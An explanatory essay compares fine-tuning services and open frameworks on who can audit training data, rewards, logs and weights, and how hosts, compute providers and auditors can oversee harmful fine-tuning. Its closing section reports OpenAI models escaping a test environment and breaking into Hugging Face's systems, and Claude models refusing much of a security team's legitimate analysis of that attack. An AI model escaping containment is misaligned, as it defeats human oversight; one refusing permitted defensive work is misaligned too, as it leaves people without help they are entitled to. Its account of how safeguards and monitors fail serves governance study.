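# Open and Proprietary Fine-Tuning Platforms: Auditability and Oversight of Misuse

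## How fine-tuning platforms work and who sees what

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further, on new data or new rewards, to change its behaviour. A bank might fine-tune a general language model to sort complaints, and a hospital might fine-tune one to write discharge notes in its house style. Most organisations cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, so they start from one that somebody else has made. A developer can pay a company to do the computing, or run publicly available training software on machines it rents or owns.

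The choice between open and proprietary platforms affects cost, convenience and who can inspect the training. Fine-tuning can, deliberately or accidentally, weaken the safeguards that a model's maker built in or add harmful behaviour. This is usually called harmful fine-tuning, and both auditability and misuse oversight matter for dealing with it. Auditability is how far a named party can inspect and verify the data, method and result of a training job. Misuse oversight is the ability to notice, stop and attribute harmful use of fine-tuning or of the model it produces. People disagree about which type of platform does better on each, and much of the disagreement stems from which files and numbers go to whose computers during training.

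### Examples, rewards and what training leaves behind

A language model handles text as tokens, short pieces of words that each have a number. Its weights, or parameters, are the billions of adjustable values that determine how probable the model makes each next token. All fine-tuning methods adjust the weights, but they differ in where the signal for the adjustment comes from.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example prompts paired with the desired answers. The software computes the model's probability for each token of the desired answer and adjusts the weights to raise it. It minimises −Σ *w* log *p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the token *x*, and *w* is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for prompt tokens. The method needs little data. In its developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, OpenAI sets the minimum at ten examples and recommends starting with fifty good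 ones.

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a few lines of code that compare a number with the correct one, or another language model that follows a marking guide. According to the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, the dataset provides only the prompts, and the system generates the training signal itself. Someone who reads the whole dataset may therefore still not know which answers the training rewards.

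A common way to train a model from scores is to compare its answers to the same question. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tutorial 04*, a worked example for customers of the company's training service, has the model answer each school mathematics problem eight times and scores each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The program then computes each answer's "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average. If three of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.375, so each right answer gets an advantage of 0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero, so the program drops the group.

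Most hosted jobs do not adjust the whole model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each original weight matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices beside it, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. If *W* has *n* rows and *n* columns, *B* is *n* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *n*, with *r* much smaller than *n*. With *n* at 4,096 and *r* at 32, the default in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Documentation*, that means about 262,000 trainable values next to 16.8 million frozen ones, or 1.6 percent. The company reports that LoRA does about as well as full fine-tuning for reinforcement and for small supervised datasets, and clearly worse on very large ones. What comes out is a small file that does nothing without the original model. (The owner can also add it into the original weights and save an ordinary full-size model, after which the change no longer sits in a file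 of its own.)

Training software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at a given point in training, so that a job can resume after a crash. If the checkpoints are kept, an auditor can also use them to trace how the model's behaviour changed during training.

### Two meanings of "open"

"Open" can describe a model or the software used to train it, and the two are often confused. Open weights are parameters that the public can download. An open framework is training software with public source code that anyone can run. Neither implies the other, since a company can train a secret model with an open framework, and a customer can train an open-weight model through a host's private system. Customers do the latter on Tinker, a service sold by Thinking Machines Lab. The company publishes the customer-side code, the *Tinker Cookbook*, but does the heavy computing on its own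 private system.

Managed services can also fine-tune open-weight models. Microsoft's Foundry platform does so alongside OpenAI's models, and Microsoft cites a property-search company that customised Ministral-3B, a small model from the French developer Mistral. For models offered through what Microsoft calls serverless deployment, the customer has exclusive use of the fine-tuned version and the right to delete it, but cannot download it. A customer may therefore be unable to copy its fine-tuned weights even when anyone can copy the original model's.

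Out of the possible combinations, four arrangements cover most of what developers do:

- a managed fine-tuning service on closed weights, where the customer uploads data and settings and the host runs the whole procedure (OpenAI, Microsoft Foundry);
- a training API, mostly on open weights, where the customer's own program directs each training step and the host supplies the computing (Tinker);
- an open framework on rented machines;
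- the same framework on machines the developer owns.

One example job can help compare the platforms. Suppose an insurer wants a model that answers policyholders' questions, such as whether a home policy covers a burst pipe. It has two thousand past questions, with the relevant policy wording and its claims staff's verdict for each. It writes a grader that gives half the marks for the right verdict and half for a clear explanation. Suppose someone at the firm also adds a line to the grader that gives a small bonus to any answer that discourages the customer from making a claim.

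### The job on a managed service

OpenAI's own worked example is close to the insurer's case. In OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* a fictional company trains a model to answer questions about its security practices with "yes", "no" or "needs review", plus an explanation. (OpenAI is winding the platform down and no longer admits new users, though existing ones can still start jobs for the time being.)

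The insurer would first upload its questions in a file. Each line holds a prompt and any extra fields the grader needs, here the staff's verdict and a reference explanation. The insurer would then send the grader as part of the job request. OpenAI's example grader gives equal weight to an exact-match check on the verdict and a score from 0 to 1 that a second language model assigns to the explanation. The scoring instructions include the example company's complete security policy so that the scoring model can check answers against it. The insurer's policy wording would go to OpenAI in the same way.

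After an automated screening of the files, OpenAI samples several answers to each prompt, runs the grader on every answer, and updates the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. It repeats the sampling, grading, and updating until the data runs out or the customer stops the job. OpenAI describes the update method as "policy-gradient", a general family that includes the group comparison above, but the code for it runs only on OpenAI's machines.

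This leaves the host with a detailed record. At every step the platform logs the average reward, the errors, and the number of tokens the model spent on reasoning. OpenAI recommends watching the token count because a sudden change is a sign that the reward is altering the model's behaviour. At each validation step, a periodic test on questions outside the training set, the platform stores the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's scores together. It also keeps the three checkpoints with the best validation scores. The customer can read the logs and use the checkpoints, but the weights stay with OpenAI, and policyholders' questions reach the finished model through OpenAI's standard interface. The Responses API, one of the interfaces on which a fine-tuned model can run, stores answers for 30 days by default.

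So the discouragement bonus sits in plain text in the host's possession. Whether anyone there would read it is another matter.

Microsoft's service works similarly to OpenAI's. It supports reinforcement fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini for customers in general and of GPT-5 by invitation. A sample job request that Microsoft (2026) published includes the grader, as requests to OpenAI do. The "endpoint graders" that Microsoft has offered in a private preview may be an exception, since their name suggests that they get scores from a network address. If the customer runs the program at that address, the customer could keep the scoring rule, and Microsoft would hold only the answers and the scores.

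A host may also hold training data without looking at it. Microsoft says it follows strict "eyes-off" privacy policies for customers' training data, though it warns that in its global training tier the data and the resulting weights may move to another region. The eyes-off policy protects customers' privacy but makes misuse harder to oversee, because a host that has promised not to look at the data needs automated checks to detect misuse.

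### Tinker's four calls and what they carry

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, launched Tinker, a language model fine-tuning service, on 1 October 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service*, 2025). Tinker was first available in a private beta (InfoQ, *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning*). On 12 December 2025, the company ended the waitlist and opened the service to everyone (Thinking Machines Lab, *Tinker* announcement).

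Tinker started with 14 models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and has since added more than 20 others, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). By late 2026, the company's *Models & Pricing* listed models ranging from a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters to Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro with 2.8 trillion. The list also includes Thinking Machines Lab's own Inkling, whose full weights are public, as Axios noted in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). "Mostly open weights" is still accurate, because the service terms allow for company models that customers may not download.

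According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* overview for developers, the customer writes a simple program that runs on an ordinary computer without graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do the work of training), and the company spreads the computation over its own GPUs. The program works through four calls:

- `sample` sends a prompt. The host's machines generate one or more answers and return them, along with the probability that the model gave to each token.
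- `forward_backward` sends training examples. The host runs the model over them and computes the gradient, the direction in which each trainable weight would have to move to improve the result.
- `optim_step` applies that gradient, at a learning rate the customer picks. The weights do not change until this call.
- `save_state` stores a checkpoint. In Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* reference the customer can give it an expiry date, from an hour to ten years away, or none at all.

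The company says customers keep control of their data and training loop. This is true, but it is easy to misread as a claim that the data and training loop stay private. The documentation is precise enough to check what leaves the customer's systems.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* lists the contents of each training example. For supervised fine-tuning, the customer sends the text as tokens, the target tokens, and a weight for each target token. For reinforcement learning, the customer sends the tokens, the targets, the log-probabilities recorded when the model wrote the answer, and the advantages. The server rejects any other fields for these reinforcement learning methods. The log-probabilities are needed because the model may have changed slightly between writing an answer and training on it. The basic method corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by *p*/*q*,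 the token's current probability divided by its probability when the answer was written. Anyone with the model's tokenizer, the program that maps tokens to text and back, can turn the tokens back into words.

That list does not include a reward function. In the mathematics tutorial, the customer's program holds the scoring code and the correct answers, and sends out the advantages but not the code or the correct answers. At the first training step of the published run, Tinker generated 128 answers (eight for each of 16 problems), of which nine were right. The customer's program discarded every group of eight whose scores were identical and sent back 56 answers with advantages attached. The host therefore received advantages for fewer than half of the answers it had generated.

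Customers can also write their own loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. This formula normally stays on the customer's computer, although the overview describes `forward_backward` as a call that takes "your data and loss function". Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* describes the process. The server computes the log-probabilities of the target tokens and returns them. The customer's computer applies the formula, works out how the loss would change with each log-probability, and sends back only those numbers, as weights. The server then trains on a weighted sum that has exactly the same gradient as the original formula. This method takes 1.5 times the computation and up to three times as long. The host sees whether each token's probability is being pushed up or down, and by how much, but not why. The developer reference lists an exception, a type of custom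 loss that runs on the server, for which the customer's data is sent unchanged.

The insurer's program would send a policyholder's question and the policy wording to Tinker and get eight answers back. The grader, running on the insurer's own computer, would compare them with the claims staff's verdict, mark the explanations and add the bonus. The program would then turn the marks into advantages, send the answers back with `forward_backward`, call `optim_step` and move on to the next batch. By the end, Thinking Machines Lab would have received the questions, the policy wording, every answer and most of the advantages, but not the staff's verdicts, the marking guide or the line about discouraging claims. An analyst there could compare high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and perhaps guess that something besides accuracy was earning marks, whereas an analyst at OpenAI could read the line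 itself.

Information about the reward can still reach the host. If the insurer's grader is itself a language model running on Tinker, the host receives the grading instructions as an ordinary prompt. The 2025 documentation includes an example that uses a Tinker-hosted model as a judge for evaluation.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) also permit the company to review customers' datasets, prompts and outputs, but do not require it to. The company can see later outputs only while the customer keeps running the model on its platform. Customers can export the trained weights from Tinker in a standard format, optionally encrypted so that only holders of a chosen key can open the stored files. This encryption does not hide the model from the host, whose machines trained it. But once the insurer moves the weights to its own server, policyholders' questions no longer pass through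 Thinking Machines Lab.

Other companies now sell similar services. Fireworks AI keeps data, losses and rewards in the customer's local program and runs the model operations remotely, and Baseten offers calls with the same names plus a download function. Customers can also split a job between hosts. In a recipe from Sail Research, Sail generates the answers and Tinker applies the weight updates. Tinker never receives the answers that the customer's program discards, and Sail doesn't need the advantage values, so neither company holds the full record that a single host would.

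### The job on an open framework

Well-known open frameworks for reinforcement learning include verl, which began at ByteDance; SkyRL, from a group at the University of California, Berkeley; and TRL, from Hugging Face, which runs the main public site for model weights. The insurer would download one of them and an open-weight model, then run both on GPUs it controls. The steps are still sampling, grading, computing advantages, and updating, but the insurer now runs all of them itself.

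Code for a training job on the user's own machine can look almost identical to code for a hosted one. Together AI's *RL Training* documents a training server that, like Tinker's, uses a training client and bundles of tokens, log-probabilities and advantages, but the server address in the example is the user's own machine. As with Tinker, the user's script scores the answers. An auditor who has only the insurer's script would also need to know which server the script connected to before being sure who else had access to the run.

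The University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* attributes most of the engineering difficulty to running one's own GPUs, where the user must handle distributed training, memory management and fault recovery. A small insurer may not employ anyone who can do this, so it may pay a host instead.

When a customer fine-tunes a model on rented machines, the only outside party is the cloud company that owns the hardware. It knows the account holder, the type and number of machines, the hours used, and the volume of network traffic. It does not ordinarily receive the dataset, grader or training log, and a fine-tuning run may look much like any other heavy GPU work. Its physical control of the machine could in principle let it read disks and memory. Customers who worry about that can rent machines with confidential computing, which encrypts a running program's memory so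 that the machine's operator can't read it. Microsoft (2024) made such machines generally available with Nvidia's H100 GPUs, and lists the Royal Bank of Canada among the users of its confidential computing. This protects customers' privacy, but it also removes most of the cloud company's already limited ability to notice misuse.

When the insurer fine-tunes a model on its own machines, no outside platform is involved. The site that published the weights can count the download, but the model's original developer learns nothing about what happens afterward. The insurer has the questions, the grader with its bonus, the framework's source code, every log it chose to write, the weights, and the policyholders' later conversations.

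### Who can see what

The table shows technical access, meaning who could look at each item if they wanted to and their promises allowed it. In all four arrangements, the general public and regulators without legal powers see no part of the job unless one of the parties shares it. The only exception is the public source code of a framework.

| | Managed service, closed weights | Training API | Open framework, rented machines | Open framework, owned machines |
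|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customer and host | Customer; host gets the tokens in each call | Customer; machine owner in principle, unless confidential computing prevents it | Customer |
| Reward | Customer and host, which holds the grader | Customer holds the grader; host gets advantages or per-token weights | As for data | Customer |
| Training code | Host; customer knows only the settings | Customer has the training loop; host has the system that runs it | Framework: anyone. Customer's own script: as for data | Framework: anyone. Customer's own script: customer |
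| Logs | Host has metrics, answers and scores; customer can read them | Host can record the calls; customer keeps scores and its own logs | Customer; machine owner has billing and usage records | Customer |
| Weights | Host; customer can use but not download them | Host during training; customer too, after download | As for data | Customer |
| Later outputs | Customer and host | Customer; host only while the model runs there | Customer and whoever runs the model for it | Customer |

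The host sees less and the customer sees more as fine-tuning moves from a service like OpenAI's to machines the customer owns. A customer who owns the machines could give an inspector everything, including the exact code and weights. An OpenAI customer could not provide the code or weights even if it wanted to, because it never had them.

That is why calling a platform "auditable" requires saying who or what is being audited. An audit of the customer checks whether the insurer trained for the purpose it declared, on data it had a right to use, and with a reward it would defend in public. On a managed service, the host has nearly all the records needed for this audit. On Tinker, the host has most of the data but only limited information about the reward. With an open framework, an inspector depends on what the insurer chooses or is legally required to produce, and the insurer could leave out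 the line about discouraging claims.

An audit of the host checks whether the company trained the model it named, on the files it received, with nothing added. It also checks whether the company leaves customers' data alone as promised and holds large and small clients to the same acceptable use policy, the contract terms on what a service may not be used for. These checks are hardest on a managed service, where the customer has only the host's own logs and the model's answers to go on. A Tinker customer knows every call its program made and can usually take the resulting weights elsewhere for examination. Users who train on their own machines have no host to audit. Anybody can read the framework's code, which shows how a run would work but not what data a particular user put in.

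An auditor can also test the finished model without knowing how it was made. With access only to its answers, an auditor can ask it a thousand insurance questions and count how often its answers discourage people from making valid claims. With access to the weights, several auditors could run such tests independently and also examine the model's internals, and no host could refuse them or see what they asked. These tests might well reveal the effect of the insurer's bonus as a pattern in the answers. To show that the pattern was deliberate, auditors would need the grader, which only the insurer and, on a managed service, the host have.

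## The case for hosted services as the point of control

Supporters of hosted fine-tuning want the host to prevent misuse. They argue that it can intervene at several stages, from sign-up through the finished model's ongoing use.

### What a host can do during a job

The insurer has to open an account before it can train anything on a hosted service, and the host can tie every later request to that account. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), which classifies twenty ways to govern AI models while people use them, surveyed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four identify accounts and keep logs that link requests to customers. But an identified account is not a verified legal identity, and logs expire. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and customers can apply for an exemption that keeps their content out of them. Google's standard period is 90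 days. If a policyholder complains six months after a bad answer, the relevant logs may already be gone at either company.

A managed service that has received the insurer's questions and grader can also refuse the job before training starts. This prevents misuse only to the extent that the host can tell a harmful dataset from a harmless one.

When training on a managed service ends, nobody can use the model until the host puts it into service. In that time, the host can ask the original and fine-tuned models the same questions and compare their answers. Ansari rates reports of such tests as adequate even against a fine-tuner with a state's resources, because they show how far a model has moved from its baseline. But Ansari flags the rating for reconsideration, since a fine-tuner in charge of the testing could skip it, test a different model or publish only the good results. If the host runs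 the test on weights it holds, a customer can't do any of this, though the host still could. The test also has to cover the relevant behavior. A standard check for dangerous content would probably pass a model that nudges policyholders away from valid claims.

After release, the host can look for patterns in policyholders' questions and the model's answers, and slow or close the account. Anthropic's usage policy sets out a sequence from throttling to suspension to termination. Together with the account record and the training file, the questions and answers let an investigator trace a harmful answer back to the model, the training job and the customer who ordered it. If the insurer had trained the model on its own machines, only the insurer could trace the answer this way.

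Suspension works because the host keeps the weights. Heim and Egan make the same point about hardware in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*. A government that licenses chip exports can decide which country receives the chips first but has no direct control over later transfers, whereas a cloud company that rents out chips can keep restricting access. Similarly, a host can keep restricting access to a model it runs but has no direct control over a downloaded copy. Most of this argument therefore does not apply to customers who export their weights from Tinker, although the host may still have a record of the training.

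### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's learned refusals, so the case for hosting depends heavily on safeguards that training cannot alter. Ansari separates enforcement into three levels, which differ in what a fine-tuner would have to control to remove each one.

| Level | Examples | A fine-tuner can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| In the model | Learned refusals and other behaviour that depends on the weights | By changing the weights |
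| In the software around the model | Rules on which tools the model may use; a sandbox, meaning an isolated environment where it can run code | Only by also controlling that software |
| At the provider | A separate moderation program, usage limits for each account, suspension | Only by also controlling the platform |

If the insurer trains and runs the model on its own machines, it controls all three. On a managed service, it can change the model's behaviour but not the provider's controls. The customer often controls the software around the model too, because customers commonly write the program that connects a model to their own tools. Of the four vendors Ansari surveyed, only OpenAI supplies a ready-made sandbox; the other three give customers guidance on building one. So hosting reliably preserves mainly the provider's own controls.

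Ansari also scored each of the twenty mechanisms against four adversaries (the model's developer, the company deploying it, the user and the fine-tuner), each with low, medium or state-level resources. Output filtering scored "inadequate" against a fine-tuner with medium or state-level resources. Limits on an agent's actions, sandboxing and emergency shut-off (which includes suspending a customer) scored "partial" against a fine-tuner with medium resources and "inadequate" against one with state-level resources.

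These scores are low for tools a host would rely on, but they follow from a deliberately harsh rule. Ansari scored each mechanism as a whole and gave no credit for provider-side parts that survive fine-tuning, while acknowledging that a reader who did give credit would score some mechanisms higher. Those parts are the ones that matter for hosted fine-tuning, so the taxonomy supports the case for hosted control better than its scores suggest. The scores are still largely one author's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty ratings of how close each mechanism is to practical use and agreed exactly on five.

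A safeguard can also survive fine-tuning but fail to detect misuse. A provider's moderation program stays in place however the insurer changes the weights, but if it checks only for violence and malware, it will allow a polite answer that talks someone out of claiming for a burst pipe. No provider's program covers a model running on someone's laptop, and Ansari notes that no shared monitoring system exists there.

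### Staged release

That last gap makes the timing of open-weight releases important. Thinking Machines Lab took up the question in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026). The paper starts with the benefits of openness: people can shape models for their own work and inspect the choices that went into them, and expertise does not collect in a few laboratories. But nobody can take published weights back, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, also notes.

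Thinking Machines Lab's main example of what could go wrong is cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers, and had written working exploits without human guidance. Such a model could help defenders find and patch holes, but it could also help attackers break into unpatched systems. Thinking Machines Lab considers the net effect uncertain and concludes that releasing weights indiscriminately is unsafe.

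On this argument, safety depends on society's defences as well as on the model. The same weights do less damage once organisations can patch quickly and catch attacks in progress. But defenders learn to do those things by working with capable models, and giving more people access to these models also increases the number who could misuse them.

Thinking Machines Lab proposes widening access to a model in stages. Before publishing the weights, the developer can offer monitored access through an interface, hosted fine-tuning, and access for vetted defenders. At each stage it should choose "the most open option the evidence supports". A model that is too risky to publish today may become publishable as defences improve, and the stages have to move fast enough for what defenders learn to stay relevant. Hosted fine-tuning lets outsiders adapt the model while the developer keeps the weights and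 can still withdraw access. Thinking Machines Lab treats hosting as a stage on the way to openness, so a case for permanent hosting would need a further argument.

The decision to release a model's weights depends heavily on what counts as enough evidence. For its own Inkling models, the company mainly asked whether release would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and its tests suggested it would not. It also considered whether features such as ease of customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use. However, comparing new models with existing ones can let the accepted level of risk rise over time, since each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Evidence from the monitored stages is also biased, because people who mean harm have good reason to wait until they can download the model. A year with little misuse on a monitored service may therefore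 be a poor guide to what happens afterwards.

The company has not yet had to withhold much under this plan. When Axios reported Inkling's launch two weeks before the post, the full weights were already public and the model was open for fine-tuning on Tinker. Inkling-Small came closer to a staged release, since a preview came first and the weights were to follow after testing. The more powerful successors that Axios says are in training will be a harder test of the plan. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety work on open-weight models, which could help build the defences that the argument relies on. The company also has a commercial interest in the plan, because one of the stages it recommends is the product it sells.

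### Compute providers as intermediaries

A customer that every fine-tuning host turns away can still rent GPUs and run an open framework, so some researchers would put duties on the companies that own the GPUs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government have cloud companies identify who is developing the most advanced models on their hardware, much as banks identify their clients.

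*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers: protecting models from theft, keeping records of who used how much computing, verifying customers' identities and what they report about their work, and cutting off those who break the rules. The law already requires similar things of other industries. Airlines must check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in specified cases, and banks must keep records and act against illicit flows of money. One cloud company serves many AI developers, so a regulator can reach many of them through a few firms.

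The scheme suits the training of very large models better than fine-tuning. Heim and colleagues aim it at workloads that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than a LoRA job on two thousand insurance questions. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, though they think the same powers could help there. They think providers can probably use data they already collect to recognise large-scale training and estimate how much computing it used. But a provider would have to see a customer's code or data to check what the customer trained on or to block one particular model. The cloud company that rents GPUs to the insurer could easily close the account, but it would have no way to learn of any misuse that justified doing so.

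Customers could also split a job among several providers or move it to a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues therefore want common reporting standards and international adoption.

US policy since then has still relied on intermediaries but has mostly stopped addressing what their customers train. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, partly because of large models that could help with cyberattacks. The AI policy database AGORA lists the rule as never finalised in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which relies on a copy from March 2025. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and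 Security (BIS) control remote use of restricted technology. At the time, BIS did not count cloud services as exports.

A binding rule followed in November 2026. Its purpose, according to BIS (2026), is to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The licence requirement took effect on 19 November and covers data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). According to Stan (*US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026), computing power counts as significant once it passes 12 million on a scale called "aggregate TPP", and data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

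A government can require data centres to screen their customers. But this rule sorts customers by where they are headquartered, not by what they do. It would not cover a US firm that fine-tunes a model for fraud, but it could cover a Chinese hospital group with large enough computing needs.

### Objections to relying on hosts

A host that screens data, decides what counts as abuse and closes accounts both polices and judges its customers, under rules it wrote itself. Heim and colleagues welcome some of this, and suggest that providers add AI safety terms to their contracts and enforce them without waiting for regulators. A customer suspended by mistake could lose a model it cannot download, perhaps with no appeal beyond what the contract grants. Heim and colleagues do propose some restraint, in that they separate checking from punishing, allow milder steps such as stopping a single workload,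 and in many cases would have providers give governments information only under existing legal powers.

The comparison with banks gives this reply only limited support, because banks work to internationally coordinated standards on records and identity, and AI hosts have nothing comparable. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon each filter outputs differently, so a customer who uses all four faces four sets of controls. The Cloud Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in June 2026, would do little to change this. As the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, which leaves each company considerable discretion over what to report.

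Confidentiality is the harder problem. Heim and colleagues limit this problem by relying on billing and usage records and watching only a few large companies. This works for detecting the size of a training run. But a harmful fine-tuning job differs from a harmless one in its content and can produce exactly the same bill, so a host has to examine the data to catch it. The insurer's data includes details of policyholders' homes and losses. Automated screening, with a person opening only the flagged files, reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

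Once a model is in use, monitoring extends to individual conversations, which Ansari considers legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) sees serious problems under the US Constitution's First and Fourth Amendments if the government forces compute providers to decrypt customer data or build the means to do so. Those amendments restrain the government, so the objection applies more to compulsory schemes than to a host that reviews data under its own contract. Such a host may still have to break promises to its customers, because providers use encryption and written assurances to protect confidentiality (Lu, 2025).

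The case also assumes that the host chooses to look for misuse. Screening costs money, slows jobs down and annoys customers who are wrongly flagged. Thinking Machines Lab's terms allow it to review customers' data but do not require it to. Ansari warns that most writing on the governance of models in use assumes a cooperative operator. Seventeen of the twenty mechanisms are inadequate against a state that runs its own infrastructure, and the other three are only partly effective. An ordinary commercial host is much less hostile than such a state, but it may have no interest in screening.

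Hosts can at least commit in advance to keeping records. For certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos, Google's cloud platform keeps logs of prompts and answers for 60 days, regardless of the model developer's own retention practice. Somebody still has to read the logs, and Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could ask providers to check particular customers when credible evidence points to a violation, much as tax authorities audit selectively. If a regulator with that power asked about the insurer's fine-tuning job, OpenAI could hand over the grader that gave a bonus for discouraging claims.

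## The case for open tools as the more auditable choice

A regulator who received that grader would still have to trust OpenAI to have kept the right records and handed them all over. Supporters of open tools want outsiders to be able to check for themselves. The non-profit research institute Ai2 writes in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) that trust comes from "allowing independent researchers to examine the evidence", not from a developer's assurances. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) adds that when a few companies write the safety rules, their blind spots affect everyone and protections fail "in ways users cannot see, contest, or repair". Mozilla's earlier *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* acknowledges that people can abuse open models, but says that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public scrutiny makes both safer.

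If the insurer fine-tunes with TRL, an open training framework, anyone can read how the code turns the grader's scores into advantages, rerun the calculation on a toy example, and propose a correction if it is wrong. OpenAI's equivalent code runs only on OpenAI's machines, so a customer who gets odd results can't easily tell whether the fault is in OpenAI's software or the customer's own grader.

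Open weights also let an auditor compare a model before and after fine-tuning. If the insurer gives an auditor its finished model, the auditor can compare its answers with those of the public original, as a host would before release, but on a machine of the auditor's choice. The auditor can also subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. If *W* is an original matrix and *W*′ its fine-tuned version, *W*′ − *W* is everything that training changed in it. After a LoRA job, this difference equals *BA*, apart from rounding, so it has at most *r* independent rows, and the auditor can check the insurer's statement that it trained with *r* at 32. The subtraction shows how much the model changed and in which layers, but not what the insurer was rewarding.

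### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes five kinds of access and lists what an auditor can do with each.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen inputs | Run standard tests; search by hand for inputs that produce bad answers |
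| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each token | Use that information to guide the search |
| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | Run stronger stress tests; study the model's internals; fine-tune it to look for dormant abilities |
| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above, on the auditor's own machines |
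| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, settings, documentation, the developer's own test results | Check the data and method; trace a fault to its source; test what the developer did not |

Black-box testing has weaknesses that asking more questions can't fix. It can reveal a failure, but no finite number of good answers proves that there are none. The result depends on which questions the auditor asks, and a developer who knows them in advance can train the model to pass. The auditor also can't test the model separately from the software around it, so on a managed service, a moderation filter could hide that fine-tuning had made the model itself less safe.

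Access to a model's internals gives auditors another kind of evidence. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model panders to users' politics. An auditor with only black-box access can collect conversations and look for pandering, but one with the weights can also train a small classifier to predict a user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics at all, which is stronger evidence against pandering than many conversations in which none appeared. The insurer's auditor could use the same method to test whether the model represents that a policyholder seems unsure of their rights. These methods are still imperfect, and a classifier can miss information that the model does represent.

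White-box access, which covers a model's internals such as its weights, doesn't include outside-the-box access to materials such as training code and data. This matters a great deal for fine-tuning because an auditor could have all the weights of the insurer's model and still not have the grader that scored its outputs during training.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit because it shows the answers a system would produce in use. Black-box tests also work on any type of model and carry less risk of leaking secrets. On this view, whether an audit needs more than this depends on the question. Black-box access is enough to count the insurer's discouraging answers, but not to show intent.

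A rigorous audit does not require public weights. Casper and colleagues describe how a closed developer could let auditors run their analyses through a special interface, or work on site in a secure room, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules, which financial auditors already follow, would reduce the risk of leaks. The argument from levels of access therefore supports giving auditors more access, and supports open weights only if closed companies won't provide that access.

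### Whose permission an audit needs

Supporters of openness think closed companies mostly won't give outside auditors deep access voluntarily. Casper and colleagues agree that, without legal requirements, developers have strong incentives to limit what outsiders see. As of January 2024, the voluntary outside audits they knew of for leading closed models had relied on black-box access and limited documentation. Biderman, of the open research group EleutherAI, told the US Senate in an older statement that companies regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits. Access can also end for ordinary business reasons. Casper and colleagues cited OpenAI's fine-tuning service as a partial route to deeper access, but OpenAI has since closed it to new users.

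An incident in July 2026 lends some support to this complaint. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude models, the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying malicious code like using it. The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, without having to ask a provider to relax any safeguards.

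The incident also shows that a host can help identify the model behind an attack. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it, or whether that model was hosted or open-weight, until OpenAI published the answer five days later. If the attacker had been running downloaded weights on private machines, there might have been no company able to identify the model.

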